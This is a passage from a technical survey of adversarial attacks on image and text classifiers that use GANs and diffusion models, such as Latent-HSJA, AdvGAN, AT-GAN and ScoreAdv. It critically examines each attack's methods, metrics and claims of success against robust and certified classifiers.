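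HopSkipJumpAttack (HSJA) uses this idea to attack images in pixel space. Na and colleagues moved it to the latent space of StyleGAN2, a version of StyleGAN, and called the result Latent-HSJA. The attacker sees only the classifier's top label. Most of their experiments are on faces, and the attack is targeted, which means that the classifier must give one particular wrong answer. They minimise

‖w_adv − w_src‖ subject to F(G(w_adv)) = y_trg

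where F is the classifier, w_src is the latent vector of the source photograph and y_trg is the target label. This is Zhao and colleagues' problem with a stricter constraint.

The attack starts from a second photograph that already has the target label. To make a picture of Alice that the classifier identifies as Bob, an encoder first maps a photograph of each person to a latent vector. The search begins at Bob's vector and moves towards Alice's, alternating between a binary search for the boundary where the label changes and an estimate of the boundary's direction. The classifier labels the current image "Bob" at every stage, so the reported success rate is always 100%, and extra queries only make the picture look more like Alice.

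Na and colleagues found that optimising the latent vector separately for each image caused overfitting, which could make the attack fail, so they used a trained encoder instead. They also tested only photographs whose reconstructions kept the original prediction, which avoids the misleading distances of zero that can arise when reconstruction alone changes the label.

Their main test used a ResNet-18 classifier that recognises 307 people. They measured the similarity between source and adversarial images with two scores, SIM and LPIPS. SIM comes from work on face recognition and is higher for more similar faces. LPIPS measures the difference between two images using features computed by a neural network, so lower is better.

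| Queries | SIM, Latent-HSJA | SIM, pixel HSJA | LPIPS, Latent-HSJA | LPIPS, pixel HSJA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.719 | 0.569 | 0.119 | 0.287 |
| 5,000 | 0.797 | 0.728 | 0.061 | 0.132 |
| 10,000 | 0.811 | 0.821 | 0.053 | 0.067 |
| 20,000 | 0.819 | 0.895 | 0.049 | 0.029 |

Latent-HSJA is clearly better with few queries, when the pixel attack still produces a visible mixture of two faces and noise. By 20,000 queries the pixel attack is better on both scores, even though the comparison favours Latent-HSJA. Latent-HSJA's adversarial image is compared with the rebuilt source G(w_src) rather than the original photograph, so its scores leave out the reconstruction error.

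Still, 20,000 queries is about a fortieth of the estimate for one of Zhao and colleagues' digits, even though a targeted attack is harder and this latent space has 18 × 512 = 9,216 dimensions. Na and colleagues also attacked Clarifai's celebrity-recognition service, with Clarifai's permission, at about 20,000 queries and $20 per image. Over five random pairs of celebrities, the average SIM was 0.694 and the average LPIPS was 0.125, so the faces changed more than in the test on ResNet-18. Five pairs are too few for a reliable average, but they show that the attack can run against a real service.

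The search can also start without a photograph of the target. Na and colleagues generated random faces and recorded which of the 307 identities the classifier assigned to them. With a generator trained on a separate collection of faces, the classifier assigned 183 of the identities at least once in 1,000 queries, and 305 in 80,000. They point out that such a face may really resemble the person, and so may not be an adversarial example, but it can serve as a starting point.

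Following the boundary is not guaranteed to find its nearest point either, because the search improves one crossing step by step and can stop where every small move increases the distance. Na and colleagues also report that some adversarial images were unsatisfactory even at a small latent distance, which undermines their assumption that nearby latent vectors produce images that look alike to people.

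Later attacks have succeeded with far fewer queries. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) compares its attacks with Latent-HSJA at 360 or 720 queries per image. Its attacks use a diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise over many steps, and they rely on the classifier's scores as well as its labels. In a simplified example with 100 starting points, nudging the sample during generation fooled the classifier only 10% of the time, because each denoising step pulled the sample back towards its original class. Changing the condition, the input that specifies what the model generates, succeeded 49% of the time with the same eight queries per step. This also makes the image more likely to really become a member of another class.

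### Adding the change to the original

Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, combine a boundary search with a correction for reconstruction error. They use an autoencoder, an encoder E and a decoder G that learn together to compress and rebuild images, in place of a GAN. For an original x with latent vector z_s = E(x), the output is

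x_adv = x + G(z) − G(z_s)

with any pixel outside the range from 0 to 1 moved to the nearer end. Only the difference between two decoded images reaches the output. At z = z_s this difference is zero, so the search starts from the exact original, however badly the autoencoder rebuilds it. When Khine and colleagues removed the correction and used G(z) directly, the images were blurred and their colours distorted.

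The search also makes better use of each boundary point. After estimating the perpendicular to the boundary at a point z_b, it looks for the next boundary point on a semicircle whose diameter runs from z_s to z_b. No point on the semicircle is farther from z_s than z_b is, so the latent distance cannot increase. Lines from any point on a semicircle to the two ends of its diameter meet at a right angle, so if the boundary is flat and the estimate is exact, the semicircle meets the boundary again at the point nearest to z_s. Real boundaries curve and the estimates are noisy, so the search repeats these steps, using 30√t queries for the estimate in round t.

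Khine and colleagues summarise their results at 5,000 queries as an SSIM above 0.99 and an LPIPS below 0.01. SSIM compares the local structure of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. In their detailed results for untargeted attacks on ordinary photographs of objects and scenes, SSIM ranged from 0.992 to 0.996 across six classifiers, as summarised, but LPIPS was higher than in the summary, at 0.010 to 0.019. Targeted attacks on the same classifiers changed the images more, with SSIM between 0.906 and 0.967 and LPIPS between 0.058 and 0.144. LPIPS did fall to 0.0068 when they attacked a classifier that identifies faces.

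Khine and colleagues also report a large advantage over Latent-HSJA on faces, but the comparison is doubtful. Their figures for Latent-HSJA are identical to those that Na and colleagues published, which measure similarity to the rebuilt photograph. The two sets of SIM scores may also measure different things, because Khine and colleagues describe SIM as structural similarity, while Na and colleagues take it from face recognition. Khine and colleagues say Latent-HSJA's SIM stalls near 0.82 because of reconstruction error. But that score compares two generated images, which excludes reconstruction error, so the cause more likely lies in the search or the latent space.

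For targeted attacks, if the starting latent vector does not produce the target label, Khine and colleagues adjust it for up to 50 steps to reduce a classification loss. This requires the gradients of a classifier, but they do not specify which one. If it is the classifier under attack, the attacker needs more than black-box access to its labels.

They argue that the correction expands the search from k dimensions, where k is the number of latent variables, to as many as 2k. Their theorem proves only that the set of all differences G(a) − G(b), where both a and b can vary, has at most 2k dimensions. During an attack z_s stays fixed, so the search covers a copy of the decoder's outputs, shifted to pass through x. This copy has at most k dimensions. The better results probably come from starting at the exact original rather than from extra directions.

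The shifted images are also no longer outputs of the decoder, so they may not lie on the data manifold even if every output does. Suppose an autoencoder rebuilds a slanted 7 as an upright one, and the search moves the upright stroke to the left. The difference between the two outputs removes ink where the upright stroke was and adds ink beside it. Adding this difference to the original would leave much of the slanted stroke in place and draw a second stroke next to it. Small changes mostly avoid this problem because they add and remove little ink.

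In practice the changes are small. The search minimises latent distance, but a shorter latent step generally also changes the original's pixels less, and Khine and colleagues judge the result by its similarity to the original. Against a vision transformer, a more recent type of image classifier, the average l2 length of the change after 5,000 queries was 3.9. Spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in each image, that is 0.01 per number, close to the ε = 0.007 that Goodfellow and colleagues used on photographs. Like norm-bounded adversarial images, the images found by this latent search look natural because they hardly differ from a real photograph.

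## Attacks on image classifiers

Zhao and colleagues applied their method to two image tasks, classifying handwritten digits and distinguishing photographs of churches from those of towers. They present the results mainly by showing each original image beside its adversarial example, and treat the difference as evidence of how the classifier decides. Later papers on attacks with generative models mostly report success rates instead, often against classifiers designed to resist norm-bounded attacks.

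### Digits, churches and towers

On MNIST, Zhao and colleagues attacked a random forest of five decision trees, which labels 90.45% of test digits correctly, and LeNet, which gets 98.71% right. They started from test digits that neither the GAN nor the classifiers had seen during training.

In one pair, the vertical stroke of a 5 becomes fainter and LeNet's classification changes to 3. This makes sense because a 5 has a stroke at the upper left where a 3 has none. But if the stroke fades far enough, people will also read the digit as a 3, and LeNet's classification will be correct.

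The adversarial examples against the random forest usually look closer to the originals than those against LeNet, so Zhao and colleagues conclude that the forest is less robust. But their forest has only five trees, which makes it an unusually easy target. If three trees vote "5" and two vote "3", a single pixel that crosses a threshold in one tree can reverse the result. Forests of a hundred trees or more usually classify about 97% of MNIST digits correctly, and one tree rarely decides the vote.

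Some visible changes may also have nothing to do with the new label. If the decision boundary is flat and lies at distance d, the random search typically first crosses it at a radius of about 2d. A step of that length moves d towards the boundary and √(4d² − d²), or about 1.7d, sideways. The sideways movement does not affect the classifier's label, but it can still thicken or bend strokes. One could test whether the faint stroke caused LeNet's new label by fading only that stroke in the original 5 and querying LeNet again, but Zhao and colleagues report no such test.

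Their other target is a multilayer perceptron, a plain neural network without convolutional layers, which sorts the LSUN photographs into "church" and "tower". When its answer changes from "church" to "tower", roofs become sharper, buildings become narrower, or a tree turns into a tower. It also relabels a photograph of the Eiffel Tower as "church" when a woman in it turns into a building and the tower gets narrower. Since narrowing occurs with both changes of label, it can't explain either one by itself.

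This classifier is a weak target, as it labels only 71.3% of test photographs correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The test set therefore already contains many realistic photographs that it gets wrong. If the search starts from one of these, it can end up correcting the classifier, because it accepts any change of answer. When the altered picture still shows the same kind of building, the new answer is the right one. The two categories also overlap, since many churches have towers, and once a tree has turned into a tower, "tower" is a reasonable label for the picture. The LSUN pairs are good evidence that the generator can make coherent changes to a colour photograph, but they do little to show that the method finds real mistakes.

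### Starting from a label

Song and colleagues start from a label and a random latent vector, with no original image. This requires a generator that can draw, say, a 7 on demand. They used an auxiliary classifier GAN (AC-GAN), in which the generator g(z, y) receives a label y as well as a latent vector z, and an extra network c learns to predict labels. They trained it with the Wasserstein loss and gradient penalty, so the generator minimises

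E[−C(g(z, y)) − log c(y | g(z, y))]

The first term is the usual WGAN term, with C as the critic. The second penalises images for which c gives the requested label a low probability. It is 0.11 if that probability is 0.9, and 4.6 if it is 0.01. Song and colleagues trained the AC-GAN on all the images in each dataset, including the test images, because they assumed an attacker would have plenty of data.

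The generator then stays fixed while gradient descent adjusts z. To make an image that people label y_src and the target classifier f labels y_trg, the attack minimises L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂, where

L₀ = −log f(y_trg | g(z, y_src))

L₁ = (1/m) Σ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0)

L₂ = −log c(y_src | g(z, y_src))

L₀ falls as f assigns more probability to the wrong label. L₁ is zero while each of the m latent numbers stays within ε of its random starting value zᵢ⁰, and grows as any of them moves further away. This term is meant to keep the images varied, since the searches for one class might otherwise all end at the same image. L₂ is small if the auxiliary classifier c still recognises y_src. Song and colleagues hoped that c and f would make largely unrelated mistakes, so an image that fooled f would seldom fool c.

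In the MNIST experiments, however, λ₂ was 0, so only the generator's label input and the short distance from a random starting vector kept the images in the right class. On the other datasets, λ₂ was 100. The search takes 100 to 500 steps and restarts from a new random vector if it fails. Every step requires white-box access to f.

Song and colleagues explain why their attack works by extending the linearity argument of Goodfellow and colleagues. If the classifier's score is roughly linear in the latent vector z, small changes to all m of its entries add up to a large change in the score. They also argue that when the classifier f disagrees with the label requested from the generator, f is more likely to be wrong than the generator. They reason that a linear map with independent random weights amplifies small changes less when it has fewer inputs, and the generator has far fewer inputs than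 the classifier. They call the assumptions behind this argument strong, and trained networks do not have independent random weights. The labels that people gave the images are better evidence for their claim than this argument is.

In a second version of the attack, the output is

g(z, y_src) + ε_attack · tanh(τ)

where τ has one entry for each number in the image. The function tanh returns values between −1 and 1, so no pixel changes by more than ε_attack. This adds a norm-bounded attack to the generated image, and the optimisation adjusts z and τ together. The limit was 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on the other datasets. If a lookup table of test images replaced the generator, only the noise would remain to optimise, as in FGSM and PGD.

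### Success against robust classifiers

Song and colleagues attacked two kinds of robust classifier. One kind, the certified defence, comes with a proof about particular images. Wong and Kolter's version computes bounds on the scores the network could give any image in the box of images within ε of a digit. If the correct label has the highest score even in the worst case, no norm-bounded attack with that ε can change the network's answer. The other certified classifier they attacked is by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang.

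Adversarial training adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data, but it does not prove that the resulting network is robust. Song and colleagues attacked the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on adversarial images made with PGD, and two residual networks (ResNets) of their own. One ResNet classifies digits in photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset, and the other classifies faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, as female or male.

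| Classifier under attack | Norm-bounded attack | Song and colleagues, no added noise | Song and colleagues, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan and colleagues, MNIST | at most 35.0% | 86.6% | not reported |
| Wong and Kolter, MNIST | at most 5.8% | 88.8% | not reported |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| ResNet, SVHN | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| ResNet, CelebA | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

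In the first two rows, the norm-bounded figure is the highest success rate that any attack with ε = 0.1 could achieve. In the other rows, it is the measured success rate of untargeted attacks that make small changes. Song and colleagues' own attacks were untargeted against the certified classifiers and targeted against the rest.

The rates in the two columns differ greatly, but they measure different things. A norm-bounded rate is the share of existing images for which the attack works. Song and colleagues' rate is the share of their finished images that people gave the intended label, by majority vote among five crowd workers. The classifier gets every one of these images wrong, because the search returns only misclassified images, and failed starting points do not lower the rate. The 88.8% figure therefore means that most of the finished images are valid, not that 88.8% of random starts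 lead to an error.

The rate also varied by digit. Against the two certified classifiers, it was 48.3% and 57.3% for 1s but above 80% for all other digits. A 1 is usually a single stroke, so the attack can probably change little before people stop reading it as a 1.

### Why the certificates still hold

For a certified digit x with label y, the proof states that

f(x′) = y for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ 0.1

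The classifier is guaranteed to label any image within 0.1 of a certified 7 as "7". Every valid adversarial 7, which people read as a 7 but the classifier labels "2", must therefore lie outside the boxes around all the certified 7s.

Natural-looking images can easily fall outside those boxes. Moving a digit one pixel to the right turns some pixels on its edge from black to white, a change of 1.0 in the max norm, which is ten times the certified limit. In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) examined ten digits from a similar attack of their own. They chose digits that looked like the training data, yet reported a max-norm distance of 0.838 to the nearest training image.

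The attack by Song and colleagues shows how little of the space of readable digits the certificates cover. They say explicitly that it does not break the defences. A norm-bounded attack can show the same thing once ε exceeds the certified limit. PGD succeeded 86.0% of the time against the first certified classifier with ε = 0.31, and 83.5% of the time against the second with ε = 0.2. PGD images with changes this large look obviously altered, whereas the GAN's images look more natural.

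### Transfer to other classifiers

Song and colleagues tested whether the digits that fooled Mądry and colleagues' network would also fool other classifiers. They removed the digits that people had labelled differently and gave the rest to the other classifiers. The table shows how many each classifier labelled correctly.

| Classifier | Ordinary digits | Generated digits | Generated digits with noise |
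|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' design, ordinary training | 99.5% | 95.1% | 78.3% |
| ResNet, ordinary training | 99.3% | 92.7% | 73.8% |
| ResNet, adversarial training | 99.4% | 93.7% | 84.9% |
| Raghunathan and colleagues | 95.8% | 77.1% | 78.1% |
| Wong and Kolter | 98.2% | 84.3% | 63.0% |

Song and colleagues call this moderate transfer, which overstates the result for the generated digits without noise in the first three rows. A network of the same design, trained only on ordinary digits, classified 95.1% of these digits correctly. This suggests that most of the errors are specific to the classifier under attack. It also supports the human labels, since the outputs of independent classifiers match them. An attacker with only black-box access would do much better with the noisy version against four of the five classifiers, and the added noise is the norm-bounded part of the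 attack.

### A generator of norm-bounded noise

A GAN can also speed up the older kind of attack. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, introduced AdvGAN, whose generator takes an existing image x and outputs a change G(x) to add to it. The discriminator compares x + G(x) with real images. The full loss is

L = L_adv + α·L_GAN + β·E[max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c)]

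L_adv is small when the target classifier gives the chosen wrong label, L_GAN is the ordinary GAN loss, and the last term penalises changes longer than c. In their experiments, Xiao and colleagues also limited each pixel's change to 0.3 on MNIST and to 8 brightness levels out of 255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. AdvGAN images are therefore norm-bounded adversarial examples, even if they look natural.

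Once trained, the generator no longer needs the target classifier. It makes 1,000 adversarial images in less than 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM and over three hours for an optimisation attack. In a test on MNIST, adding the discriminator raised the attack's success rate from 91.1% to 98.3%.

To attack a black-box classifier, Xiao and colleagues train a local copy on the target's outputs and attack the copy. A copy trained only on ordinary images poorly predicts the target's behaviour on adversarial ones, so they alternate between training the generator against the copy and updating the copy with the target's outputs on the latest adversarial images. On two CIFAR-10 classifiers, this raised the attack's success rate from 10.3% to 78.5% on one and from 13.3% to 81.8% on the other.

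AdvGAN did far less damage to robust classifiers. Xiao and colleagues report that it came first among black-box attacks in Mądry and colleagues' public MNIST challenge, although the classifier still read 92.76% of the digits correctly. With white-box access during training, AdvGAN lowered this accuracy to 88.93%. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.3, the limit that the network had been trained to withstand.

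### Training the generator to attack

Song and colleagues search for a new latent vector each time, because their generator has no information about the target. Dunn and colleagues change the generator itself. They begin with an ordinary conditional GAN and continue its training with an extra loss. For a generated image x̂ with requested label y, this is

l = f(x̂)_y − max over c ≠ y of f(x̂)_c

where f(x̂)_c is the classifier's score for label c. The loss is positive while the requested label leads and negative once another label overtakes it.

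Adding this loss directly to the GAN loss severely impaired training. Dunn and colleagues found that the two losses pushed the generator in almost exactly opposite directions when training began from random weights. The conflict was much weaker in a generator that had already learned to make realistic images. They also transformed the losses so that the reward for fooling the classifier levels off once the generator succeeds. When the original loss l is −3, the slope of the transformed loss is about 0.05, compared with 1 when l is positive. Some training steps used only the GAN loss, because without them nearly all the images fooled the classifier but looked unrealistic.

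In the attack on Wong and Kolter's certified classifier, crowd workers gave the requested label to 80% of the misclassified digits. Unlike Song and colleagues, Dunn and colleagues also provide a baseline. They asked workers to label images from the ordinary GAN that the classifier happened to get wrong, and the workers agreed with the requested label for 66% of them. The 80% rate is therefore a real but fairly modest improvement in validity. The larger gain is in quantity, because the ordinary GAN fooled the classifier far less often.

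The main argument for changing the generator is that it can adapt to a defence. Dunn and colleagues repeatedly trained their generator against a classifier, added 80,000 of the resulting images to the classifier's training data, and trained the classifier until it labelled almost all of them correctly. After 30 rounds, more than 80% of a newly trained generator's images could still fool the classifier. The same kind of defence quickly stopped Song and colleagues' attack, because their fixed generator can produce only a fixed set of images, which the classifier can learn to label correctly.

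Two details weaken this comparison. In the test of Song and colleagues' attack, the classifier received new images at every training step, but in the other test it received them only between rounds, so the schedule may explain some of the difference. Dunn and colleagues also paid people to label images only in their main experiments, so nobody checked whether the digits in round 30 still showed the requested number. As the classifier improved, the generator might have succeeded by drawing bad digits.

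Dunn and colleagues trained BigGAN, a large generator of object photographs, to attack a ResNet classifier on ImageNet. In untargeted attacks, more than 99% of its images fooled the classifier within 40 training steps. Targeted attacks took about 100 steps to succeed with more than 10% of images. Meanwhile, the Inception score typically fell from 70 to 12, a severe loss of image quality. At that quality, the classifier may be mislabeling pictures that people could not label either.

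Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AT-GAN*, also retrain the generator, but use a different safeguard. They keep a frozen copy G₀ of the ordinary generator and train the attacking generator G₁ to minimise

α·L_a + β·‖G₀(z, y) + ρ − G₁(z, y)‖₂

where L_a is small when the classifier gives the wrong label that the attacker wants, and ρ is a small amount of random noise. For every latent vector, the adversarial image should stay close in pixels to the one that the ordinary generator would have made. Pixel distance thus returns as a measure of closeness, this time between two generated images. Dunn and colleagues object that the penalty restricts the attack without guaranteeing that the images stay within any fixed bound.

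Wang and colleagues tested AT-GAN on four MNIST classifiers trained on PGD images. Its success rates were between 90.0% and 99.7%, compared with 44.5% to 87.8% for Song and colleagues' attack. AT-GAN made 1,000 images in 0.2 seconds, while the older attack took at least two and a half minutes. Neither time includes training the generator. Dunn and colleagues raise the more serious objection that AT-GAN's success rates assume every image has the requested label. Their own figure of 80% suggests this is unlikely.

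Wang and colleagues also claim to prove that, if the pixel gap is small enough, the adversarial images follow almost the same distribution as ordinary generated ones, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The proof assumes that if the images are close, their probability densities are close too. This assumption fails if the two kinds of image lie on thin surfaces that do not overlap, in which case the divergence is infinite however small the pixel gap is.

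### Changing style and fine detail

*Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) uses StyleGAN to let an attacker choose which aspects of a picture change. StyleGAN converts the latent vector into style variables s, which control each layer of the generator, and feeds random noise η into every layer. In a generator of bedroom images, the style variables for the top layers set the camera's viewpoint, those for the middle layers select the furniture, and those for the bottom layers set colours and materials. The noise affects only fine details.

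The generator's weights stay fixed while the attack repeats the update

s ← s − ε · sign(∇ₛ J(F(g(s, η)), k))

Here g is the generator, F is the classifier, J is its loss and k is the label to which F assigns the lowest probability for the original image. Each update raises the probability of k. The update is essentially FGSM applied to the style variables, and a second formula applies the same method to the noise. Untargeted attacks usually take 2 to 10 updates and targeted ones 3 to 15. Poursaeed and colleagues set no limit on how much the pixels may change.

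Changes to the noise are hardly visible, while changes to the style can alter colours or poses and may add or remove objects. Poursaeed and colleagues generally found it easier to fool the classifier through the noise, though the different step sizes make a fair comparison hard. This finding would fit with the success of ordinary pixel noise. Their attack can also start from a photograph, after optimising the style and noise to reproduce it as closely as possible.

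Their target classifier sorts LSUN scenes into ten categories with 87.7% accuracy, which is better than Zhao and colleagues' classifier did on related data. The greater control also makes a changed prediction easier to interpret. If only the style variables for colour have changed, an engineer can rule out the furniture as the cause. But if all of the style variables change at once, the cause is hard to identify, as it was with the digits, because some of the changes may have no effect on the classifier.

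Poursaeed and colleagues object that, in Song and colleagues' method, small steps in the latent space can change an image greatly, and requiring two classifiers to disagree lowers image quality. The second criticism does not apply to the MNIST results, for which Song and colleagues switched off the auxiliary classifier's loss. Poursaeed and colleagues also report that training on their own adversarial images improves accuracy on ordinary photographs, whereas training on norm-bounded examples usually reduces it. This would make the images useful to engineers even when there is no attacker to defend against.

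### Guiding a diffusion model

Many recent attacks replace the GAN with a diffusion model. *ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) lists several from 2023 onwards and gives the usual reasons: diffusion models train more stably than GANs, make better images and cover more of the variety in real data.

Because a diffusion model removes noise in many steps, the attacker can intervene repeatedly while the picture forms, and does not have to find one latent vector that produces the whole adversarial image. At step t, ScoreAdv first estimates the noise in the current picture xₜ as

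(1 + s_c)·ε(xₜ, y) − s_c·ε(xₜ)

where ε(xₜ, y) is the model's estimate when it receives the true class y, ε(xₜ) is its estimate without a class, and s_c is a positive number. This exaggerates the difference that the class makes, which steers the picture towards y. Removing the estimated noise gives a slightly cleaner picture x̄. ScoreAdv then nudges it towards the wrong label:

x̃ = x̄ + σₜ² · s_a · ∇ log p_f(y_trg | x̄)

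The gradient indicates how to change the pixels so that the target classifier f gives y_trg a higher probability, and s_a scales that change. The factor σₜ², the amount of random noise in that step, shrinks towards the end, so the changes usually get smaller as details appear.

The next denoising step tends to remove whatever does not belong in a realistic picture of class y. This keeps the image natural but can also undo the attack, as it did in the 2026 black-box study that changed the diffusion model's condition instead. To compensate, ScoreAdv repeats the whole generation, adjusting the initial noise towards the wrong label after each attempt.

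If the attacker wants the result to resemble a particular photograph, ScoreAdv computes which regions of the photograph most influence the classifier's output. At every step, it blends those regions, with a suitable amount of noise, into the image being generated. Like the inverter in Zhao and colleagues' method, this ties the output to an existing image, but it does not require a latent vector that reproduces the photograph.

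When Huang and Tang attack ordinary classifiers, they compute the gradient from the noisy picture, which looks questionable. These classifiers have learned from clean images, so the gradient may be a poor guide early in the process, when the picture is almost all noise. When they attack systems that compare two images, Huang and Tang first predict the clean picture and compute the gradient from that, because those systems have also learned from clean images.

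On ImageNet, 97.6% of ScoreAdv's images fooled a ResNet-50, compared with 94.4% of PGD's. The gap was wider when Huang and Tang tested the images on nine other classifiers. ScoreAdv's images fooled those classifiers 51.2% of the time on average, compared with 23.8% for PGD's. AdvDiff, an earlier diffusion attack, reached 49.7%, so most of the advantage over PGD does not depend on ScoreAdv's particular design.

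When VGG19, an older convolutional network, was the original target, ScoreAdv averaged 50.9% across the nine other classifiers and AdvDiff averaged 43.7%. Two of the nine account for most of ScoreAdv's lead. Without them, the averages are 42.5% and 39.8%.

Huang and Tang compare ScoreAdv on ImageNet with norm-bounded attacks, colour changes and other diffusion attacks, but not with a GAN, so their argument against GANs on that dataset relies on general claims about GANs and diffusion models. They also mistakenly attribute Song and colleagues' use of an auxiliary classifier to Zhao and colleagues.

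Their definition of success also omits the human label. An image counts as a success if the diffusion model made it for class y and the classifier labels it y_trg. Because the nudges push the image towards y_trg, some of these images may really show that class.

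## Attacks on textual entailment classifiers

In textual entailment, also known as natural language inference, a classifier f predicts how one sentence, the hypothesis h, relates to another, the premise p. The correct label is entailment if h must be true given p, contradiction if h cannot be true given p, and neutral if h could be either true or false given p. Zhao and colleagues keep the premise fixed and search for a new hypothesis h′ that changes the classifier's prediction, meaning f(p, h′) ≠ f(p, h).

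### Captions of the same photograph

The sentences come from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). They gave crowd workers the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and asked them to write three more captions, one definitely true of the photograph, one that might be true and one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the examples in the instructions were "There are animals outdoors" (true), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (possibly true) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (false). About 2,500 workers contributed, and the corpus has 570,152 sentence pairs.

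Earlier datasets were ambiguous about whether two sentences referred to the same thing. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" if both sentences are about the same boat, but the pair is neutral if they may be about different boats. In SNLI, both sentences describe the scene in one photograph, so a worker would normally assume that "the man" in the hypothesis is the man in the premise. Bowman and colleagues say that this greatly reduces the ambiguity but does not remove it.

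Four more workers also labeled about a tenth of the pairs. At least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of these pairs, but all five agreed for only 58%. A single worker's label matched the majority 89% of the time, and agreement was weakest on neutral pairs. A classifier that answers "neutral" for a contradiction therefore makes a mistake that people also make fairly often. Answering "entailment" for a contradiction is a more serious error.

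### Why a GAN cannot write words directly

An image generator learns from small adjustments, because the critic's gradient shows how the critic's score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. A text generator cannot learn this way, because it computes a score for every word in its vocabulary and outputs the word with the highest score. A small change in the generator's parameters usually leaves the same word with the highest score, so the output stays the same and the gradient is zero. Occasionally a small change gives a different word the highest score and the output changes abruptly, but the gradient does not show when this will happen.

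Researchers had tried two ways around the problem. One treats the critic's score as a reward and trains the generator by reinforcement learning. The other gives the critic a weighted mixture of words, which can change smoothly. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarially Regularized Autoencoders*, report that the first approach often needs additional training as an ordinary language model, and that the second was hard to scale up to natural language. (Their first author is Jake Zhao, who is not the Zhao of natural adversarial examples.)

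Their own solution, the adversarially regularised autoencoder (ARAE), applies the GAN to numerical codes for sentences. An encoder E turns a sentence x into a code of 300 numbers, and a decoder writes a sentence from a code, one word at a time. The generator G only has to produce codes, which can change by small amounts. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Adjust the encoder and decoder to lower −log p(x | E(x)), which is small if the decoder gives the original sentence a high probability.
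2. Adjust the critic C to raise E[C(E(x))] − E[C(G(z))], the gap between its average scores for the codes of real sentences and for generated codes.
3. Adjust the encoder and the generator to lower the same gap.

The last step differs from training on images, where the real images are fixed and only the generator can reduce the difference between real and generated samples. Here, training also moves the codes of real sentences towards the generated ones. Without this, an autoencoder can scatter its codes in any way that lets the decoder tell them apart, and a code halfway between two sentences may decode to nonsense. To keep the critic from becoming too steep, Zhao, Kim and colleagues used weight clipping, the older method that the gradient penalty was meant to replace.

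They tested the effect by swapping words in a sentence before encoding it, then measuring the decoder's loss on the original sentence. After four swaps, the loss was 7.47 for ARAE and 9.97 for a plain autoencoder, so ARAE was better at placing an altered sentence near the original. But with no swaps, ARAE did worse, with a loss of 2.19 compared with 1.06. If these losses are totals for a whole sentence, ARAE typically gave the correct sentence a probability of about 11%, and the plain autoencoder about 35%. This is a disadvantage for an attack that begins by reconstructing the input.

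ARAE's sentences are also not very fluent. Zhao, Kim and colleagues trained a language model on real SNLI sentences and measured its perplexity on generated sentences, which is roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between at each position. Perplexity was 44.3 on ARAE's sentences and 18.8 on those of an ordinary language model. The ARAE samples they print include "Monks are running in court" and "The Two boys in glasses are all girl". ARAE did better on variety, since a language model trained on its sentences predicted real sentences slightly better than one trained on the ordinary language model's sentences. Zhao, Kim and colleagues warn that ARAE's training is sensitive to its settings and that they tried only short sentences.

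### An inverter for sentences

Zhao and colleagues adopted ARAE with a different encoder. The original uses an LSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word and carries a memory along. They replaced it with four convolutional layers, which gave more coherent sentences, and kept the LSTM as the decoder. Their generator turns a latent vector of 100 numbers into a 300-number code. Once these networks are ready, they train an inverter I, which maps a code back to a latent vector, by minimising

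E‖G(I(E(x))) − E(x)‖ + E[JSD(z, I(G(z)))]

The first term is the reconstruction error again, measured on codes instead of sentences. A small error in the code may leave the decoded sentence unchanged or replace its main verb, and the loss does not depend on which happens.

The second term uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) instead of the l2 distance used for images. The JSD compares whole distributions, so an inverter could in principle make it small by returning vectors that look normally distributed as a group, even if each vector were wrong for its code. The first term discourages this for real sentences. The JSD is defined for two distributions, but the formula applies it to two vectors, and Zhao and colleagues do not explain how they calculated it.

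To attack a hypothesis, the method follows this path:

h → E(h) → z′ = I(E(h)) → z′ + ε → G(z′ + ε) → h′

The ARAE is trained only on sentences of up to ten words. This limit suits hypotheses, which average 8.3 words and punctuation marks, better than premises, which average 14.1. Premises can be longer because the method never rewrites them.

Short steps in this latent space usually keep the grammar but can change the meaning a great deal. From "A man playing an electric guitar on stage", Zhao and colleagues obtained both "A man is playing an acoustic guitar" and "A man is playing with an elephant". Such a change in meaning would ruin the example in many text tasks. But an entailment classifier judges a relation between two sentences, so the new hypothesis can have a very different meaning as long as the correct label for the pair stays the same. For example, if the premise describes a man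 on stage, both "The man is asleep at home" and "The man is swimming" contradict it.

### From walking a dog to winning a race

In Zhao and colleagues' main-text example, the premise is "The man wearing blue jean shorts is grilling" and the hypothesis is "The man is walking his dog". He is unlikely to be doing both at once, so the label is contradiction, and all three classifiers under attack predict it correctly.

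The search against the LSTM classifier returns "The person is walking a dog", which changes the classifier's prediction from contradiction to entailment. The new prediction is clearly wrong, because nothing in the premise implies that there is a dog.

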